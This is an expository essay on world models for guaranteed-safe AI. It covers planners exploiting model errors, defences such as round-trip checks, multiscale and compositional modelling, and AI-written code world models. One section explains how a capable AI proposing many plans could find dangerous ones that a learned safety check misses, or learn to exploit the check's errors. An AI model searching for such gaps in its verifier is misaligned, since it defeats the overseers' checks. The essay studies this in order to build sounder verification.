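Reinforcement learning has a standard guarantee for planning with an imperfect model, called the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before. The total is then at most 1/(1 − γ), known as the effective horizon. Suppose too that the model has the rewards right, and that for every state and action it misjudges the probability of any set of next states by at most δ. For every policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions, the lemma states that

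|V(π) − V̂(π)| ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)².

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, improve the right-hand side to

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)),

and show that no smaller bound is possible. They track how much probability the model and reality still share after each step. This shrinks by a factor of at worst 1 − δ, as in the (1 − ε)ⁿ bound for long runs. With δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 10, the model's estimate is off by at most 0.83 out of 10. With a horizon of 100, it can be off by 50 out of 100.

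The lemma protects against an optimizer if δ covers every state and action the optimizer could reach. The policy that is best in the model is then worse in reality than the truly best policy by at most twice the bound.

Suppose the robot's model is exact except that it treats a gap between two shelves as open when it is blocked. Attempts to pass the gap make up 1 in 100,000 steps in the training data, so the average error is at most 0.00001. But at the gap the model is completely wrong, so δ is 1 and the lemma guarantees almost nothing. If the route through the gap looks shortest, the planner will send the robot there on every trip.

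A version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) shows that, for a policy fixed in advance, the average error along its own path is enough for a guarantee. But a planner chooses its path after the model's errors are in place. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) measure the difference with a coverage constant κ, the largest factor by which any policy visits a state and action more often than the data do. If the planner's robot spends 1 step in 100 at the gap, κ is at least 1,000, and the guarantee is at least 1,000 times weaker than the average error suggests. If the data never include the gap, there is no guarantee.

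### When the model reverses the order

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation through the ranking of policies. Let J(π) be a policy's value in reality and Ĵ(π) its value in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies with

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π),

so that improving the policy according to the model makes it worse in reality.

The main theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a set of policies that includes at least one policy together with all small changes to its action probabilities. On such a set, every imperfect model is exploitable unless the model and reality rank all the policies identically, or one of them gives every policy the same value. In the proof, if some small change to a policy raises its value in the model and lowers it in reality, the policies before and after the change are a reversed pair. If no such change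 exists, the two rankings are identical. The theorem still applies if the set contains only nearly optimal policies, so discarding bad policies doesn't avoid the problem. It doesn't cover finite lists of policies, and the paper leaves open when exploitation can be ruled out for them.

The theorem is less alarming than the title suggests, because the reversal may be tiny. A model that ranks a 60.01-second route above a 60-second one is exploitable by this definition. The paper acknowledges this and also considers reversals in which both differences exceed ε. If reality favours π by more than ε and the model favours π′ by more than ε, the model must misjudge at least one of them by more than ε. The simulation lemma can therefore exclude such reversals, as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

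H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2.

If ε = 1, the most that a single step can earn, H is 11 steps when δ = 0.01 and 101 steps when δ = 0.0001. Making δ 100 times smaller therefore allows planning about nine times as far ahead. Here too, δ is the largest error anywhere, so H is 2 steps for the model with the blocked gap.

A safety proof requires that any policy that meets the safety limit in the model also meets it in reality. A model that ranks every policy correctly could still put a dangerous one within the limit, so a correct ranking isn't enough. It isn't necessary either, because reversing the order of two safe routes is harmless. An engineer who can bound δ everywhere can keep unsafe policies from passing by tightening the limit by the lemma's bound, although over long horizons that may leave no acceptable policy.

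### Plans that work only in the model

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how often planning goes wrong in this way. They used three published world models, DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM, which predict lists of numbers that summarize future images. Their main planner, the cross-entropy method, samples 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and samples the next round around those. They also tested MPPI, another widely used sampling planner.

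In a task called Wall, an agent must go through a door to reach a goal in another room. When the cross-entropy method planned with the world model DINO-WM, the share of problems solved rose to 56 percent after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts success and the plan fails. A planner's adversarial rate is the share of problems that it solved in some round but failed with its final plan. Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the rate ranged from 0 to 68 percent. It was at least 14 percent in seven combinations and at most 8 percent in the other six, so exploitation of the model's errors is common but not inevitable.

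The failures on Wall were traced to faulty position labels in the training data, which led the model to underestimate by half how far an action moves the agent. The model's validation loss looked normal. Retraining on corrected labels cut the adversarial rate from 52 to 5 percent.

The proposed defence is a round-trip check. These models predict one state for every five actions. A small network takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates the sum of the five actions between them, and the planner's cost rises if this estimate differs from the sum in the plan. For example, if the plan's actions add up to 10 units but the network estimates 5, the plan gets a penalty. The check raised success from 39 to 76 percent on Wall, and from 56 to 94 percent for MPPI with JEPA-WM, while adding at most about 3 percent to planning time. It brought no significant gain for planners that already had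 a low adversarial rate.

### How well the defences hold up

Tian and colleagues also tried several other remedies on the Wall task.

| Remedy | Problems solved by the final plan |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Keep actions within the range of the training data | 52% |
| Stop the search early | 56% |
| Penalize disagreement among five networks | 61% |
| Round-trip check | 76% |
| Correct the training labels | 82% |

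An uncertainty penalty ranks plans by V̂ − k·u, where u is the estimated error of the score and k sets how cautious the planner is. If the real error never exceeds k·u, no plan's penalized score exceeds its true value. With k = 3, the planner with 1,000 routes picks an unfamiliar one about 1 time in 100 rather than 99 times in 100. However, this works only if u is accurate. If u is 0.1 for every route, the penalty doesn't change the ranking. Search then favours plans whose uncertainty the model underestimates.

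An ensemble estimates u by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree. Networks trained on the same bad labels may agree on the same error, which could explain why the ensemble did worse than the round-trip check on Wall.

Keeping plans close to the training data can fail in two ways. In Cube, a task where a robot arm moves a block, only 3 percent of actions fell outside the range of the training data, and restricting actions to that range didn't lower the adversarial rate. The failing plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. Scoring plans by how familiar their predicted states looked was at best slightly better than chance at telling failing plans from good ones, because the planner had searched for plans whose predicted ending looked like success.

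The round-trip check is also a learned network with its own errors. When Tian and colleagues doubled the number of search rounds with the check in place, success on Wall fell from 76 to 65 percent. The longer searches may have been finding plans that pass the check but still fail.

### Training the simulator against its user

Dann and colleagues treat the planner as an opponent while building the simulator. They set the goal as

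minimize over simulators: max over policies of |V(π) − V̂(π)|.

One network learns the simulator, and another estimates where the simulator's predictions differ most from real transitions. A policy then earns reward for reaching those places in the real environment, and the simulator trains on what the policy finds there. Finding the worst-case policy is, in effect, an ordinary reinforcement learning problem whose reward is the simulator's error.

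In five control tasks, this method reduced prediction error in the most sensitive regions, such as where a foot hits the ground, by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with standard training. In the pendulum task, average error rose, although error in the sensitive regions fell. In a second experiment, new policies trained only in the resulting simulators came close to the best possible performance in all four tasks, while those trained in simulators built the standard way failed in three.

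The "real" environments in these experiments were physics simulations, where a fall does no damage. In the second experiment, the method took a million steps in the "real" environment. In a warehouse, a policy looking for a simulator's worst errors would have to try the risky manoeuvres itself until someone supplied another source of data. Even if the error is halved, a later planner could still exploit what remains.

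The adversary can also exploit its own score. In *PROWL*, Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) trained an adversarial policy to expose the errors of a video model of Minecraft. When the policy was only weakly constrained to play like a human, it learned to swing the camera around, which raised the prediction error without teaching the model much. With stronger constraints, prediction error on unfamiliar tasks was about 2.5 percent lower than after the same amount of extra training without an adversary. They ran each configuration only once.

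### When a capable AI proposes the plans

In guaranteed safe AI, a capable AI system may propose the plans or programs that the verifier checks. If the world model is a sound over-approximation, its errors only make plans look worse than they are. The verifier may then reject some safe plans, but it will not accept an unsafe one, however many the system tries. A robust Markov decision process has the same property if the real probabilities always lie within its uncertainty sets.

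Suppose instead that the model is approximate, and a check based on it wrongly passes 1 dangerous plan in a million. If a system proposes a single dangerous plan by mistake, the check will almost certainly stop it. But if dangerous plans score best on the system's task and it tries 10 million of them, about ten will pass. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is over 99.99 percent. This can happen even if the system doesn't know that the plans are dangerous. A statistical guarantee for each plan separately has the same weakness, so the guarantee needs to cover all plans at once or account for the number tried.

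This also limits the idea that an AI system could keep rewriting a program until it passes. Repeated attempts are harmless against a sound compiler check, but when the check is a learned estimate of whether a program is dangerous, the system learns from each rejection, and its attempts amount to a search for dangerous programs that the estimate misses.

Greater capability could help if developers train the system on real outcomes. A system whose knowledge of the warehouse is more accurate than the model could avoid a route that works only in the model. But if training rewards the system for passing the check, the same knowledge could help it find errors in the check.

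A nearly sound model can still fail this way if one of its premises is false. A planner that optimizes for speed will often leave little more than the 1.7 metres of clearance that the warehouse robot's proof requires, because leaving more would slow the robot down. If the floor is oily, the robot needs 3.3 metres to stop. A robot that usually keeps 4 metres away from people would probably still stop in time, but the optimized one would be too close.

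## Can models of different parts and scales be joined into one?

The warehouse robot's proof treats braking power as a single number, b. That number depends on how rubber grips concrete, which depends on the molecules in both. How often the robot has to brake depends on shift patterns and deliveries. A safety proof for something larger, such as a power grid, would have to join many models that different specialists built at different levels of detail. The proof would then depend on the connections between the models as well as on the models themselves.

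### Why one level isn't enough

An atom-by-atom simulation typically advances about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) per step. Simulating one second of braking would take about 10¹⁵ steps, each covering about 10²³ atoms per gram of rubber. A model of the whole warehouse runs quickly, but it can't predict how oil affects b because it contains no surfaces or molecules. Scientists therefore calculate a few numbers with the fine model and use them in the coarse one.

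The simplest way to do this is averaging, which mathematicians call homogenization. Suppose the casing of the robot's battery consists of equally thick layers of two materials that alternate, with heat conductivities of 1 and 100. The ordinary average, 50.5, is correct for heat that flows along the layers. Heat that crosses them has to get through the poor conductor, and the correct figure is

2/(1/1 + 1/100) ≈ 1.98.

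An estimate based only on the proportions could be wrong by a factor of 25. Homogenization theory derives the right average conductivity from the arrangement. It also proves that a uniform material with that conductivity behaves almost like the layered one, as long as the layers are thin compared with the casing.

Even if the arrangement is unknown, the theory shows that any equal mixture of the two materials has a conductivity between 1.98 and 50.5, and an engineer can use this interval as an uncertainty set. But the averaged model predicts a smooth temperature, which can hide a hot spot inside one layer. A specification about the hottest point needs a separate bound on how far the extremes depart from the average.

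### Running a fine model inside a coarse one

Where no formula gives the average, a program can compute it on demand. The mathematicians Weinan E and Björn Engquist proposed a general scheme for this in 2003, the heterogeneous multiscale method. For a liquid plastic flowing through a pipe, it might work like this:

1. A coarse program divides the pipe into cells and finds how fast neighbouring layers of liquid slide past each other in each cell.
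2. It has no formula for the resulting friction, so it starts a molecular simulation of a tiny box of liquid that slides at the same rate.
3. Once the box has settled, the program averages the friction in it and uses the result to advance the flow.

If each box is a thousandth as wide as its cell in every direction, the molecular simulation covers a billionth of the volume. The method assumes that each box settles faster than the flow changes and is typical of its cell. If a bubble forms between the boxes, the coarse program receives no information about it.

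Chemists often divide a system by place instead. A reaction in an enzyme may break bonds among a few dozen atoms while thousands of others push and pull on them. Ordinary classical models keep bonds fixed, so chemists use quantum mechanics for the reacting atoms and classical mechanics for the rest. The total energy is

E = E(quantum region) + E(classical region) + E(coupling).

Martin Karplus, Michael Levitt and Arieh Warshel won the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on models that combine a quantum region with a classical one. Much of the difficulty is in joining the two. If the boundary cuts through a bond, chemists often cap the cut end in the quantum region with an artificial hydrogen atom. They also have to decide in advance where the reaction will happen, because a bond in the classical region can't break in the model even if it would in reality.

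### Coarse equations that don't close

Renormalization repeats the step from fine to coarse many times. Take a long row of tiny magnets that each point up or down, and let K measure how strongly neighbours tend to align. Physicists can remove every second magnet by summing over both of its directions. The remaining magnets follow the same kind of model with a new strength K′, where

tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

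If K starts at 1, it falls to 0.66, 0.35 and 0.11 over three rounds, so magnets that are far apart are nearly independent. Similar calculations explain why many microscopic details stop mattering at large scales, which helps in building a simple coarse model.

On a square grid of magnets, the same step creates new interactions between magnets that aren't neighbours and among groups of four. Repeating the step creates more, so physicists have to cut the list off somewhere. Scientists call this a closure problem because the coarse equations depend on terms that only the fine level can supply.

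The best-known closure problem is turbulence. Engineers usually want the average flow, so they split the velocity u into an average ū and a fluctuation u′. The equations of flow contain products of velocities, and the average of a product isn't the product of the averages. If the velocity is 1 metre per second half the time and 3 the other half, its average is 2 and the square of that is 4, but the average of the squares is 5. The difference of 1 is the average of u′². An equation for this term contains the average of u′³, whose equation contains a fourth power, and so on without end.

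Simulating every eddy avoids the problem, but the number of grid points needed grows roughly as the 9/4 power of the Reynolds number, which compares a flow's speed and size with its viscosity. At a Reynolds number of 10 million, that is about 6 × 10¹⁵ points. Engineers usually approximate the missing term instead. A common closure treats the eddies as extra viscosity and fits the amount of that viscosity to measured flows. It can work well for similar flows but badly for others, such as air that separates from a wing.

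A safety proof can use a range for the term instead of its exact value. If fluctuations never exceed 1.5 metres per second, the average of u′² is between 0 and 2.25, and a coarse model that permits every value in that range is sound. Someone still has to justify the 1.5 limit, and the range may be too wide to prove anything useful.

The philosopher Robert Batterman discusses such problems under the name "the tyranny of scales". In one of his examples, engineers use equations that ignore atoms to calculate how a steel beam bends, but these equations don't give the beam's stiffness. Averaging over a perfect lattice of atoms doesn't give it either, because real steel contains grains, voids and other structures much larger than atoms. Batterman concludes that neither a purely bottom-up nor top-down account works, and that scientists have to model the structures in between.

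This complicates level 4 on the scale by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, where a formal proof connects the world model to fundamental physics. The laws of physics don't determine how a foundry cooled a particular beam, so the proof would need measurements of that beam among its premises. An inspector could supply some of these measurements, and limits like those for the battery casing require only the proportions of the materials.

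### How errors build up

Suppose each step of a calculation adds an error of at most δ and multiplies the error it receives by at most L. The total error after n steps is then at most

δ + Lδ + L²δ + … + Lⁿ⁻¹δ = δ·(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1),

or nδ if L is exactly 1.

| L | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Just under 10δ | Just under 10δ |
| 1 | 50δ | 100δ |
| 1.1 | About 1,160δ | About 137,800δ |

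Suppose the final answer has to be within 1 centimetre after 50 steps. If L, the factor by which each step multiplies earlier errors, is 1.1, each step has to be accurate to about 0.009 millimetres. If L is 0.9, 1 millimetre per step is enough. Lowering L can therefore help more than improving each model. For example, a robot that keeps steering back towards a line on the floor shrinks its old errors, but a robot that only counts wheel turns can't. If the last model in a chain feeds back into the first, the factor for the whole loop has to stay below 1, much as in the small-gain condition.

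These are worst-case figures, and real errors may partly cancel. In a chain of models from different sciences, each link also has its own L, which may be hard to find. *Formal scientific modeling*, an American Institute of Mathematics report on a January 2026 workshop about global health, lists how uncertainty spreads across linked models among its open problems. The participants also formed a group to study how to join models with different time scales. For example, an infection may last days in one person, while the epidemic lasts months.

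### Gluing models at a shared boundary

Passing numbers between programs by hand easily leads to mistakes. Compositional modelling languages instead make joining models part of the mathematics. *Double Categories of Open Systems* (Baez, 2025) explains the main idea through electrical circuits. An open system is like a box with terminals that can connect to things outside it. Each terminal may have a type, such as a voltage or a number of people, and a modeller composes two boxes by joining terminals of the same type.

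Some languages distinguish inputs from outputs, so when two boxes are connected, the first affects the second but not the reverse. Baez points out that this is at best an approximation in nature, where influence usually runs both ways. The alternative is for models to share variables. If two models both contain the number of infected people, joining them produces one model with a single such number, which both parts change.

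A Petri net is a diagram of places, which hold quantities, and transitions, which turn some quantities into others. One small net can describe infection. Its places are S, the susceptible people, and I, the infected, and its transition takes one person from each and returns two infected people. Another net describes recovery, with a transition from I to R, the recovered. Under the law of mass action, each transition happens at a rate proportional to the product of its inputs. The nets become

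- infection: dS/dt = −βSI and dI/dt = βSI
- recovery: dI/dt = −γI and dR/dt = γI.

Gluing the nets at I means adding their contributions to it, which gives a standard epidemic model:

dS/dt = −βSI, dI/dt = βSI − γI, dR/dt = γI.

If 990 people are susceptible and 10 are infected, with β = 0.0005 and γ = 0.1 per day, then at first about 5 people catch the disease and 1 recovers each day. The number of infected people rises until only 200 susceptible people are left, when βS equals γ, and then falls, which neither net can produce on its own.

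Category theory, the branch of mathematics behind these languages, guarantees that modellers get the same model whether they join the diagrams before or after translating them into equations. Libkind, Baas and colleagues (2022) explain in *An Algebraic Framework for Structured Epidemic Modeling* that the order in which modellers join several parts doesn't matter either.

Libkind and colleagues also assign types to the places and transitions. In their types for diseases such as malaria, every place holds either hosts or mosquitoes. The software can then block an attempt to glue a group of hosts to a group of mosquitoes, and it rejects a transition that turns one into the other. In another of their type systems, every transition returns as many people as it takes in, so the total population stays constant in any model that fits that system.

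### What the software has been used for

AlgebraicJulia is a family of programs that implement these ideas. According to Baez, its developers used it in 2020 to recreate part of the UK's main COVID model. Epidemiologists who had helped run Canada's COVID modelling then pointed out that their field more often uses stock and flow diagrams, which allow more general rates than mass action. They worked with the developers on StockFlow, a package for these diagrams. *Compositional Modeling with Stock and Flow Diagrams* (Baez, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses StockFlow to join models of vaccination, infection without symptoms, and the course of the disease with symptoms. The result is a simplified version of a model that Saskatchewan used for daily reporting.

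CatColab, a newer program from the Topos Institute, lets people build models in several such languages. Its overview page, Topos Institute's *CatColab*, shows models of an epidemic, swirling fluid and the feedback loops of a cap-and-trade scheme. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.5* (2026) added gluing for Petri nets in March, and Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026) did the same for stock and flow diagrams in June. All of the program's languages now support joining models by shared variables. Most of these uses are demonstrations or reconstructions of existing models, so they show that the tools work but not that the tools improve predictions.

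Rebuilding a model formally can expose assumptions that are not visible in its equations. Hosgood (2026), in *Why build a categorical model?*, redrew a published model of the immune response to a virus. In its equations, infected cells die at rate δI, while virus appears at rate pI and interferon, a signalling protein, at rate qI. These terms fit a diagram in which dying cells release both substances, but they also fit one in which cell death, virus production and interferon production are separate processes. A drug that keeps infected cells alive would stop the release of virus in the first diagram but not in the second. Hosgood also admits to often making errors when turning a diagram into equations by hand, a step that software can do automatically.

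### A language for every kind of model

Petri nets and stock and flow diagrams cover only some of what a safety proof might need. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) wants a common language in which modellers can express and combine specialised ones. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, sets out the requirements:

- It has to mix discrete and continuous change. A robot's controller switches between driving and braking, while its speed varies smoothly.
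- It has to allow deterministic, random and nondeterministic behaviour in the same model.
- States need not be finite in number or have finitely many dimensions. The state space only has to be σ-compact, which means that a sequence of compact pieces covers it, as the intervals from −1 to 1, −2 to 2 and so on cover the number line.
- It has to represent both Bayesian uncertainty, such as a sensor's failure rate estimated from logs, and Knightian uncertainty, such as a bare limit on how fast people walk.
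- It has to be able to describe neural networks, since some of the systems to be verified contain them.

Ammann compares the ambition to the 1970 relational model, which modern databases are built on. ARIA's project list, *Safeguarded AI*, includes work on several kinds of Petri nets and on abstractions that span scales.

Nondeterminism and randomness behave differently when models are joined. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, give the usual rules for placing two systems side by side. For nondeterministic systems, the joined model permits every combination of their next states. This is sound, though it may include combinations that never happen. For random systems, the rule multiplies the probabilities of their next states, which assumes that those states are independent. If a robot has two brakes that oil on the floor can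 disable together, the joined model greatly underestimates the chance that both fail. A modeller can fix this by adding the floor as a third part that affects both brakes. A language with Knightian uncertainty could instead allow for every way the failures might be related.

Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness in models of epidemics, climate or economies. Consistency is a much weaker goal, because two models can contain the same wrong population figure.

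### Assumptions and guarantees

Gluing models together doesn't prove anything about the result, and checking a large joined model all at once may be impractical. Assume-guarantee reasoning, which Capucci and Myers trace to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli in 1985, lets engineers check the parts separately. Each part has a set of safe states, an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. The engineer proves two things:

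1. If the part is in a safe state and its input satisfies the assumption, its next state is safe.
2. If the part is in a safe state, its output satisfies the guarantee.

Suppose the robot's drive moves its speed halfway towards the commanded speed at each step, and speeds up to 1 metre per second are safe. If the current speed and the command are both at most 1, the next speed is too. The drive therefore assumes commands of at most 1 and guarantees a speed of at most 1. A planner that guarantees commands of at most 1 satisfies this assumption, so the pair is safe. If the engineers replace the planner, the proof for the drive still holds, and they only have to check that the new planner also guarantees commands of at most 1.

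Two parts can even rely on each other. Imagine two robots on opposite sides of an aisle, each of which stays on its side as long as the other does. We can show without circular reasoning that both always stay on their own sides, because they start there and each robot's move depends only on the other's current position. If both are on their own sides at one step, they will also be there at the next.

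Capucci and Myers prove a general rule for any wiring of this kind. The guarantees of the parts, together with the assumption about the outside world, have to imply every part's assumption and the guarantee for the whole. Under another of their rules, a certificate for a coarse model also applies to a detailed one if the coarse model correctly tracks it. A coarse model of the averages in a turbulent flow doesn't meet this condition, because the next average depends on fluctuations that the model leaves out. Either the coarse model has to permit every value the missing term could take, or the proof needs a margin for the mismatch, like the one Bousias and colleagues use for their quadrotor.

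The main new result concerns systems that change continuously. A Lyapunov function φ measures how far a system is from rest, somewhat like its energy. The condition on it is

dφ/dt ≤ α(a) − κ(φ),

where α(a) limits how hard an input a can push the system away from rest, and κ(φ) is how strongly the system settles. A small input can then cause only a small lasting disturbance.

Suppose a leading robot's speed is off by x, with dx/dt = −x + a, and a following robot's speed is off by y, with dy/dt = −y + x. If φ = x²/2 and ψ = y²/2, some algebra gives

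dφ/dt ≤ a²/2 − φ and dψ/dt ≤ φ − ψ.

In the sum of these, the two φ terms cancel. The follower has used up all of the leader's settling, and the result doesn't show that φ ever shrinks. Counting φ twice solves this:

d(2φ + ψ)/dt ≤ a² − (φ + ψ) ≤ a² − ½(2φ + ψ).

If a never exceeds 0.1, the follower's error eventually settles to about 0.2 or less. The true limit is 0.1, so the proven bound is somewhat conservative. Capucci and Myers use "slack" for the amount of settling that a connection may use up. Slack adds up with each connection, so engineers have to check that enough settling remains at the end. Their results are theoretical so far, and they leave practical tools to later work.

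### What a correct join leaves out

These methods guarantee that a joined model represents its parts faithfully, but not that the parts are true. Libkind and colleagues fitted one of their joined models to five months of COVID data from the US state of Georgia, and its estimate of the initial population was wrong by a factor of about ten. The software had joined the parts correctly, and the modellers could learn from the mismatch only that something in the parts needed to change.

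Types have the same limitation. A model that fits the types for mosquito-borne diseases can't include infection from mother to child. Libkind and colleagues note that this may contradict what doctors know about a particular disease. If it does, the type check enforces a false assumption.

Joining models doesn't add an interaction that is missing from all the parts. In the equations Baez, Li and colleagues give for their simplified COVID model, only people with symptoms infect others. One part describes how people enter and leave the state of being infected without symptoms, but joining it to the rest doesn't make them infect anyone. If infected people with and without symptoms were equally numerous and equally contagious, the model would count only half of the new infections. Libkind and colleagues avoid a similar gap in a model of vaccinated and unvaccinated people by adding a third part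 for contact between the two groups, though the other two parts would fit together without it.

Baez adds that nobody has yet proved theorems about how glued Petri nets with rates behave over time. One known result for joined systems of differential equations is that steady states of two parts combine into a steady state of the whole if the flows match at the boundary. But this doesn't show whether the whole system will ever reach that state.

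Every diagram of joined parts implies that they affect each other only through the connections shown. Suppose the model of a robot connects its battery and brakes only through an electrical cable. If the battery also heats the brakes, the model omits that effect. A machine with 20 parts has 190 pairs of parts, and an engineer would have to consider heat, vibration and much else for each pair.

Assumptions about inputs partly solve this problem, because they can limit a quantity that the model already contains without specifying what affects it. If the proof for the brakes assumes only that they stay below 80 °C, it covers heat from any source, and a thermometer can check the assumption while the robot runs.

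## Should AI write the model as a program or learn it as a neural network?

People wrote most of the world models described so far. Doing the same for a hospital or a national power grid would take specialists years, so researchers want AI to do much of the work. A language model can write the world model as a program, or developers can train a neural network on recordings until it predicts what happens next. Experts can audit a program line by line, so it could reach level 3 on the scale by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, while a trained network usually stays at level 1. According to the 2026 survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, learned models reproduce their environments closely but are hard to verify, while programs are easier to verify but each environment needs a new one.

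### Propose, test, repair

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in English and records of five games. The procedure then ran as follows:

1. The language model writes a program that lists the legal moves, computes the next position and keeps score.
2. Other software turns each recorded move into tests, such as whether the program predicts the position that actually followed.
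3. When a test fails, the language model receives the error message and repairs the program. The software keeps several versions, so it can go back to an earlier one if a repair leads nowhere.
4. The loop stops when a version passes every test or the budget runs out.

A standard search algorithm then used the finished program to plan moves. In nine of ten games, four of them invented for the study, this method did at least as well as letting Gemini choose moves directly. Gin rummy, whose scoring has several stages, was too complicated for the language model to program accurately. After 500 calls to the model, the program still passed only about three-quarters of the tests on new games.

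A program for a safety proof would also need human review, and for physical systems it would need measured constants. In *VisualPatchWorld* (2026), a language model writes the form of a physical law and numerical optimization fits the constants. For the warehouse robot, the language model might write that braking reduces speed at a constant rate, and the optimizer would estimate that rate from recorded stops.

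### What the program form contributes

A correct program doesn't accumulate errors. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues tested this in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), using a framework they had built and three small simulated worlds whose true rules they knew. One world represents a software team, with a rule that adds a bug for every four units of technical debt. A language model with 7 billion parameters read the rules and wrote each world as a program. The programs reproduced all 24 test runs of 20 steps exactly. When the same model predicted each next state directly from the rules, it got none of the runs right.

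That comparison favours programs because someone had already written down the rules. Schwoebel and colleagues therefore ran another test in which the language model saw only examples.

| Method | Information | Correct at ordinary values | Correct at values ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model writes a program | Rules in words | 100% | 100% |
| Language model writes a program | 1,000 observed steps | 43% | 43% |
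| Small neural network | The same 1,000 steps | 40% | 0% |

At ordinary values, most of the program's advantage came from having the rules. At larger values, writing the model as a program also helped, since a rule such as "divide by four" works for any number. Bigger language models did no better with the examples, because the recorded actions were random and rarely built up enough debt to reveal the rule about bugs. In a related experiment, software that chose informative actions identified the right rule among 108 candidates in about 11 steps, while random actions never resolved two of the five cases. In a real warehouse, however, the most informative action might be dangerous, such as braking hard on oil near a person.

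The 7-billion-parameter model also became less accurate as the number of interacting rules grew, falling from 100 percent with 4 rules to 53 percent with 8 and 15 percent with 16. Larger models will probably handle more rules. Schwoebel and colleagues suggest writing the rules separately and joining them.

They also point out that when a program is verified, any remaining error is in the written rules or in perception, the step that turns raw observations into the program's variables. A warehouse program may have perfect rules for how people walk and still predict wrongly if the camera software has labelled a person as a shelf.

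### When the tests miss a rule

In this literature, "verified" often means only that a program passed some tests. Schwoebel and colleagues check that a program runs and stays within declared limits. When they used a weaker language model, every program it wrote passed these checks, although none was right in every case.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows that a program can pass its tests despite missing an important rule. The example is a board game with a tiebreak based on the players' remaining pieces. The tiebreak decides 2.5 percent of games played at random but about half of games between competent planners. A program without this rule scored 100 percent on its tests and was at least 98 percent accurate on the positions its planner visited. But that planner won only 40.4 percent of its games, compared with 49.5 percent for one that used the true rules.

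If a rule comes into play in a share q of random games, the chance that N test games all miss it is

(1 − q)ᴺ.

If the model omits a rule that matters in 2.5 percent of random games (q = 0.025), the chance that 100 test games fail to reveal the omission is about 8 percent. If the rule matters in only 1 random game in 10,000, the chance is 99 percent. Aguilar Martín estimates the danger of an omission by multiplying this chance by the harm the omission does in play.

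More examples didn't repair the program. The language models, from the GPT-5 family, translated the rules they were given into code but didn't infer the missing one, even from examples chosen to show it. In a second game, replacing 1 of the 2,000 random test games with one played by a trusted planner exposed the error. Because planners can exploit a model's errors, the tests have to include the situations that planning leads to. In a warehouse, that could mean letting the planner drive before anyone has shown it is safe.

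Everyday situations are harder, because they often have no official rules to test against. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to formalize 34 scenarios. For simple games, 134 of 135 programs passed the mechanical checks, but only 28 matched a reference written by people. Some mismatches may be harmless, since the score also drops when a program splits one state into two. The most common error was adding structure that wasn't in the reference.

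In one scenario from Djaffal and colleagues, a robot is arranging seats for a dinner in Riyadh. The host company wants men and women at the same tables, but a staff member says the venue prefers to separate them. Two language models turned this description into different sets of possible events. Both sets might be reasonable, so someone has to decide which consequences the world model should represent. The researchers had designed a review by human annotators but hadn't yet carried it out.

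An agent can also test a program while using it. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, tried this on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions. An agent based on GPT-5.5 wrote a program to explain what it had seen, planned with it, and stopped a plan when a prediction failed. It completed 15 of the 25 public games. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models* (2026) notes that the public games are the easier ones, and that an unknown environment generally has no complete verifier. Stopping at the first wrong prediction works well in a game, where a mistake wastes a few moves. It is less useful when a robot wrongly predicts that an aisle is empty, because the robot could hit someone before it stops.

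### What a neural world model keeps

Some surroundings are hard to reduce to a list of variables. A neural world model can learn from video or sensor readings without anyone naming the relevant objects first. Yu distinguishes several overlapping kinds, which can lose different information:

- Dreamer and similar systems compress images into a short list of numbers and predict the next list. The compression can drop a hazard, and people can't easily see what it has kept.
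- MuZero predicts only what helps it choose rewarding actions, so it may ignore a danger that doesn't affect the reward.
- Genie generates video that responds to a user's actions. The video can look convincing while the physics is wrong.
- OccWorld predicts which parts of the space around a car will be occupied. This is easier to compare with a safety limit, but such models may miss rare or hidden objects.

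All learned world models depend on their training data, and Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that the most important events, such as rare faults, may be missing from that data.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts well has also learned the underlying law. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

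F = G·m₁·m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. When they searched for a formula that described the network's answers, they found a meaningless one, and it changed with the sample of solar systems. The network seemed to rely on regularities in orbits that don't amount to a law of force. Such regularities might fail if a rocket fired its engine, a case that Newton's law handles easily.

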